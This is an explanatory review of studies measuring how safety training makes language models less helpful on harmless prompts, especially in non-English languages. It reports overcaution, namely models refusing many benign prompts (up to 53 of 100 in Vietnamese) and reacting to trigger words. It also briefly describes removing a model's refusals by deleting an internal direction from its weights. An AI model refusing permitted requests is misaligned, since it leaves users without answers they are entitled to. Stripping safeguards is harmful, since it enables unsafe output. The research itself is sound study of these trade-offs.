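The attack success rate falls from 30% to 5% in both languages, which prevents 250 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful prompts. With an equal number of harmless prompts of this kind, users lose 20 useful answers in language A and 270 in language B. If these harmless prompts are ten times as common as harmful ones, users of language B lose 2,700 useful answers for the same 250 unsafe answers prevented.

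### Comparing a model with and without its refusals

A model could answer badly in Thai because of its safety training or because its Thai is weak. To separate these causes, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with public versions of the same models that had their refusals removed. The removal method finds the direction in a model's internal states that separates harmful from harmless prompts and removes it from the weights, without further training.

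Yoon and colleagues call the original model "aligned" and the altered one "unaligned", and define two measures for each language $L$:

$$\text{Gain}_L = U_{\text{unaligned},L} - U_{\text{aligned},L}$$

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned answer is more helpful} \mid L)$$

$U$ is the share of unsafe answers to the harmful prompts in MultiJail, so the safety gain is the drop in unsafe answers that comes with the model's refusals. The safety cost is the unaligned model's win rate on harmless prompts only. GPT-5-mini compares the two models' answers in both orders, and the win rate includes weights for ties and small differences.

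The harmless prompts come from three English test sets. XSTest contains safe questions that share words with dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are meant to be harmless, and OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of 1,000 harder ones. The team sampled 100 prompts from each set and had GPT-4o translate them into five languages, which gave 1,800 prompts including the English originals.

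The table shows the safety cost in percent, averaged over the three sets. Qwen3 ran without its reasoning mode.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
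| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Average gap to English | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

The side effects were worse than in English in 13 of the 20 non-English cases. But the large gaps all come from Gemma and Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 shows the reverse, so the paper's claim that the side effects are "consistently" worse for non-English users is too strong.

A value below 50% means the judge preferred the aligned model overall, so the word "cost" is also misleading. The judge preferred Gemma's aligned version in every language, but by much less outside English. The comparison is weakest for Llama, because its unaligned version still avoided unsafe answers to about two thirds of the harmful prompts. Llama's gap may be small partly because its refusals were not fully removed.

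### Do these languages also get less protection?

The next table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, first for the unaligned version and then for the aligned one. The difference is the safety gain.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 → 7.9 | 66.0 → 6.7 | 83.8 → 5.4 | 78.7 → 6.7 |
| Chinese | 34.3 → 12.7 | 64.4 → 4.4 | 85.4 → 7.9 | 75.9 → 3.5 |
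| Vietnamese | 34.9 → 16.2 | 67.3 → 9.2 | 85.1 → 8.3 | 77.5 → 7.9 |
| Arabic | 33.7 → 15.2 | 63.2 → 3.2 | 84.4 → 8.3 | 77.1 → 7.0 |
| Korean | 29.5 → 12.7 | 67.3 → 6.0 | 82.2 → 5.7 | 75.2 → 10.2 |
| Thai | 34.0 → 8.9 | 60.0 → 3.2 | 82.5 → 3.5 | 77.1 → 6.7 |

Yoon and colleagues write that most non-English languages face a "double penalty", with a higher cost and a smaller gain than English. Their tables show this in nine of the 20 cases. A smaller gain doesn't always mean less protection, though. Qwen2.5 gained less in Thai than in English only because its unaligned version was already safer in Thai, and its aligned version still gave fewer unsafe answers in Thai. In eight cases, the non-English language had both a higher cost and a higher rate of unsafe answers than English. Some of these differences are tiny, such as one extra unsafe answer in 315 for Gemma in Korean.

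The team attributes Qwen3's lower cost outside English to safety training having less effect in other languages. The Korean results fit this explanation, since the model gave more unsafe answers in Korean than in English. But it doesn't explain the Thai results, where the cost was 12 points lower than in English even though the rate of unsafe answers was the same.

### Is the gap really due to safety training?

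Yoon and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. When they compared only answers of similar length, the average gap shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger refusals, the gap was 6.2 points for Gemma and near zero for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore appears only on sensitive-looking prompts, although about a third of Gemma's gap may have another cause.

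They also trained two versions of Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One version also got 20,000 more ordinary examples, while the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English but only 39.5–43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, so the English safety data made answers to harmless prompts less helpful mainly in English. This agrees with the result for the larger Qwen3 model, but it doesn't confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma and Qwen2.5.

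A judging model used by Neuwinger and colleagues classified about 20% of OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of the refusals counted as unnecessary were appropriate. The prompts in each language were translations of the same set, so this should affect comparisons between languages less than the absolute figures.

### Which harmless prompts do models refuse?

Most of the decline on OR-Bench-Hard comes from outright refusals. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless prompts each aligned model refused. None of the unaligned versions refused more than five. Qwen3 ran in reasoning mode for this test, and the French and Ukrainian results come from the paper's appendix.

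| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 |
| French | 33 | 23 | 46 | 15 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 19 | 39 | 52 | 9 |

Gemma's results are similar to the invented example. Its safety gain was nearly the same in English (78 points) and Vietnamese (77 points), but it refused 22 harmless prompts in English and 53 in Vietnamese.

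On the other two test sets, refusals were much rarer and explained less of the loss in quality. Another model read the judge's reasons in cases where both versions had answered, and found that the preferred answer was usually more practical or more complete. It isn't always clear that safety training caused the difference. In the paper's example of a hidden loss, a user asks how to test security cameras. The aligned model lists ten checks, and the judge prefers the unaligned model's list of fourteen.

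Over-refusal in other studies also depends on the model and the prompts. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates. The four commercial models that *HealMed* (2026) tested in nine languages rarely refused ordinary medical questions. The highest rate was GPT-4o's 2% in Zulu, or eight of 400 answers. Zulu speakers are therefore unlikely to notice over-refusal unless their question sounds sensitive.

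### Three possible causes

A model may refuse too much in a language because its training data there includes refusals but few harmless examples, though Neuwinger and colleagues' results suggest that this can't be the only cause. Their training mix included harmless prompts in many languages, yet SFT raised Olmo's over-refusal rate from 2.7% to 28.4%. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would vary the number of harmless examples in one language while keeping the refusals fixed.

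A model might also react to particular words instead of the meaning of a request. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the refusals involved race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of prompts containing the phrase "Black person". The paper interprets this as a response to English wording, though it couldn't examine the model's internals.

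The evidence for trigger words is more mixed in other languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text in a harmless way. It links Spanish refusals to swear words, which were much rarer in the French, German, Korean and Chinese data. The study suggests that models more often misread the meaning in those four languages. Gemma also refused more harmless prompts in Vietnamese than in English, which English trigger words can't explain unless the model had learned similar triggers in Vietnamese.

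The third possible cause is weak understanding of a language, but this seems to produce irrelevant answers more often than refusals. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers several African languages, found that models often refused close to half of harmless prompts. Refusal rates showed no clear difference between English and the African languages, but off-target or incoherent answers were more common in the latter. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused an average of only 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, while often answering harmful ones. The models' internal states still distinguished the two kinds of prompt well in most languages.

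The French results are further evidence against this explanation. French has far more digital text than Thai, but Llama refused 33 harmless prompts in French and seven in Thai. Yoon and colleagues suggest Llama does well in Thai because Meta officially supports it, but Meta also supports French.

Poor understanding of a language can make a model look safer than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited answers that a judge had labelled as not harmful. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70.1% of these answers were real refusals in English, compared with 23.3–60.8% in six other languages. In many of the other cases, the model failed to produce a usable answer.

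### Safe answers in the wrong language

The measured downside of safety training doesn't include answers in the wrong language, because Yoon and colleagues told the judge to ignore the choice of language. An English answer to a Thai question could therefore win. Developers have to measure separately whether a model answers in the language of the question, particularly with small models.

In the RefusEU experiments, English-only training made the 8B model safer but also made it switch to English more often. Even before this training, with its refusals removed, the model answered only 74% of Slovak prompts in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training on one language at a time often improved consistency in that language.

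This trade-off didn't appear in the 70B model, so a developer with a model of that size has little reason to accept refusals in English. For a small model, English refusals may be safer until the model gets better at the language.

### Knowledge and writing

Refusal training on its own seems to reduce general knowledge only slightly. In the RefusEU experiments, average scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, fell by about 0.3 points at most. Writing quality declined more. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as writing a polite request, and had GPT-OSS-120B rate the answers. The 8B model lost more fluency and correctness in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The 70B model often became more fluent but less correct, again mostly in low-resource languages.

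A stable knowledge score also doesn't show that a model's refusals have stayed the same. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages and found that changes in knowledge scores didn't reliably predict changes in safety. After training on Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful prompts in most cases, but it also followed fewer ordinary instructions, so its apparent improvement in safety may have been a general decline in following instructions.

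### What reduces the cost?

Adding a preference stage after SFT is the remedy for over-refusal with the most direct evidence. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, DPO reduced over-refusal on their multilingual test from 14.1% to 5.3% for Llama and from 28.4% to 19.8% for Olmo. Both models had started below 5%, so DPO reversed most of the increase in Llama but only a third of it in Olmo. On the English OR-Bench, however, DPO raised over-refusal for two of the four post-trained models, including Olmo, from 26.4% to 49.8%.

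Matched harmless examples are sensible to include, but their separate effect is unknown because the team didn't report a run without them. The same is true of the roughly 20,000 borderline prompts in the training collection, which call for partial answers. Such prompts address the point in *OR-Bench* that a model doesn't have to choose between refusing outright and giving a fully harmful answer.

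Translation can improve small models' ordinary answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues had another model translate each task into English and the answer back into the user's language. In low-resource languages, the 8B models scored higher on fluency and correctness this way than when answering directly, but the 70B models gained little. Fixing the mathematics losses after SFT on Neuwinger and colleagues' mix probably requires better general instruction data instead.

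Developers also need a way to check whether a remedy works in each language. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) provides MORBench, a test of 8,400 prompts in seven languages, but Neuwinger and colleagues note that it leaves out low-resource languages.
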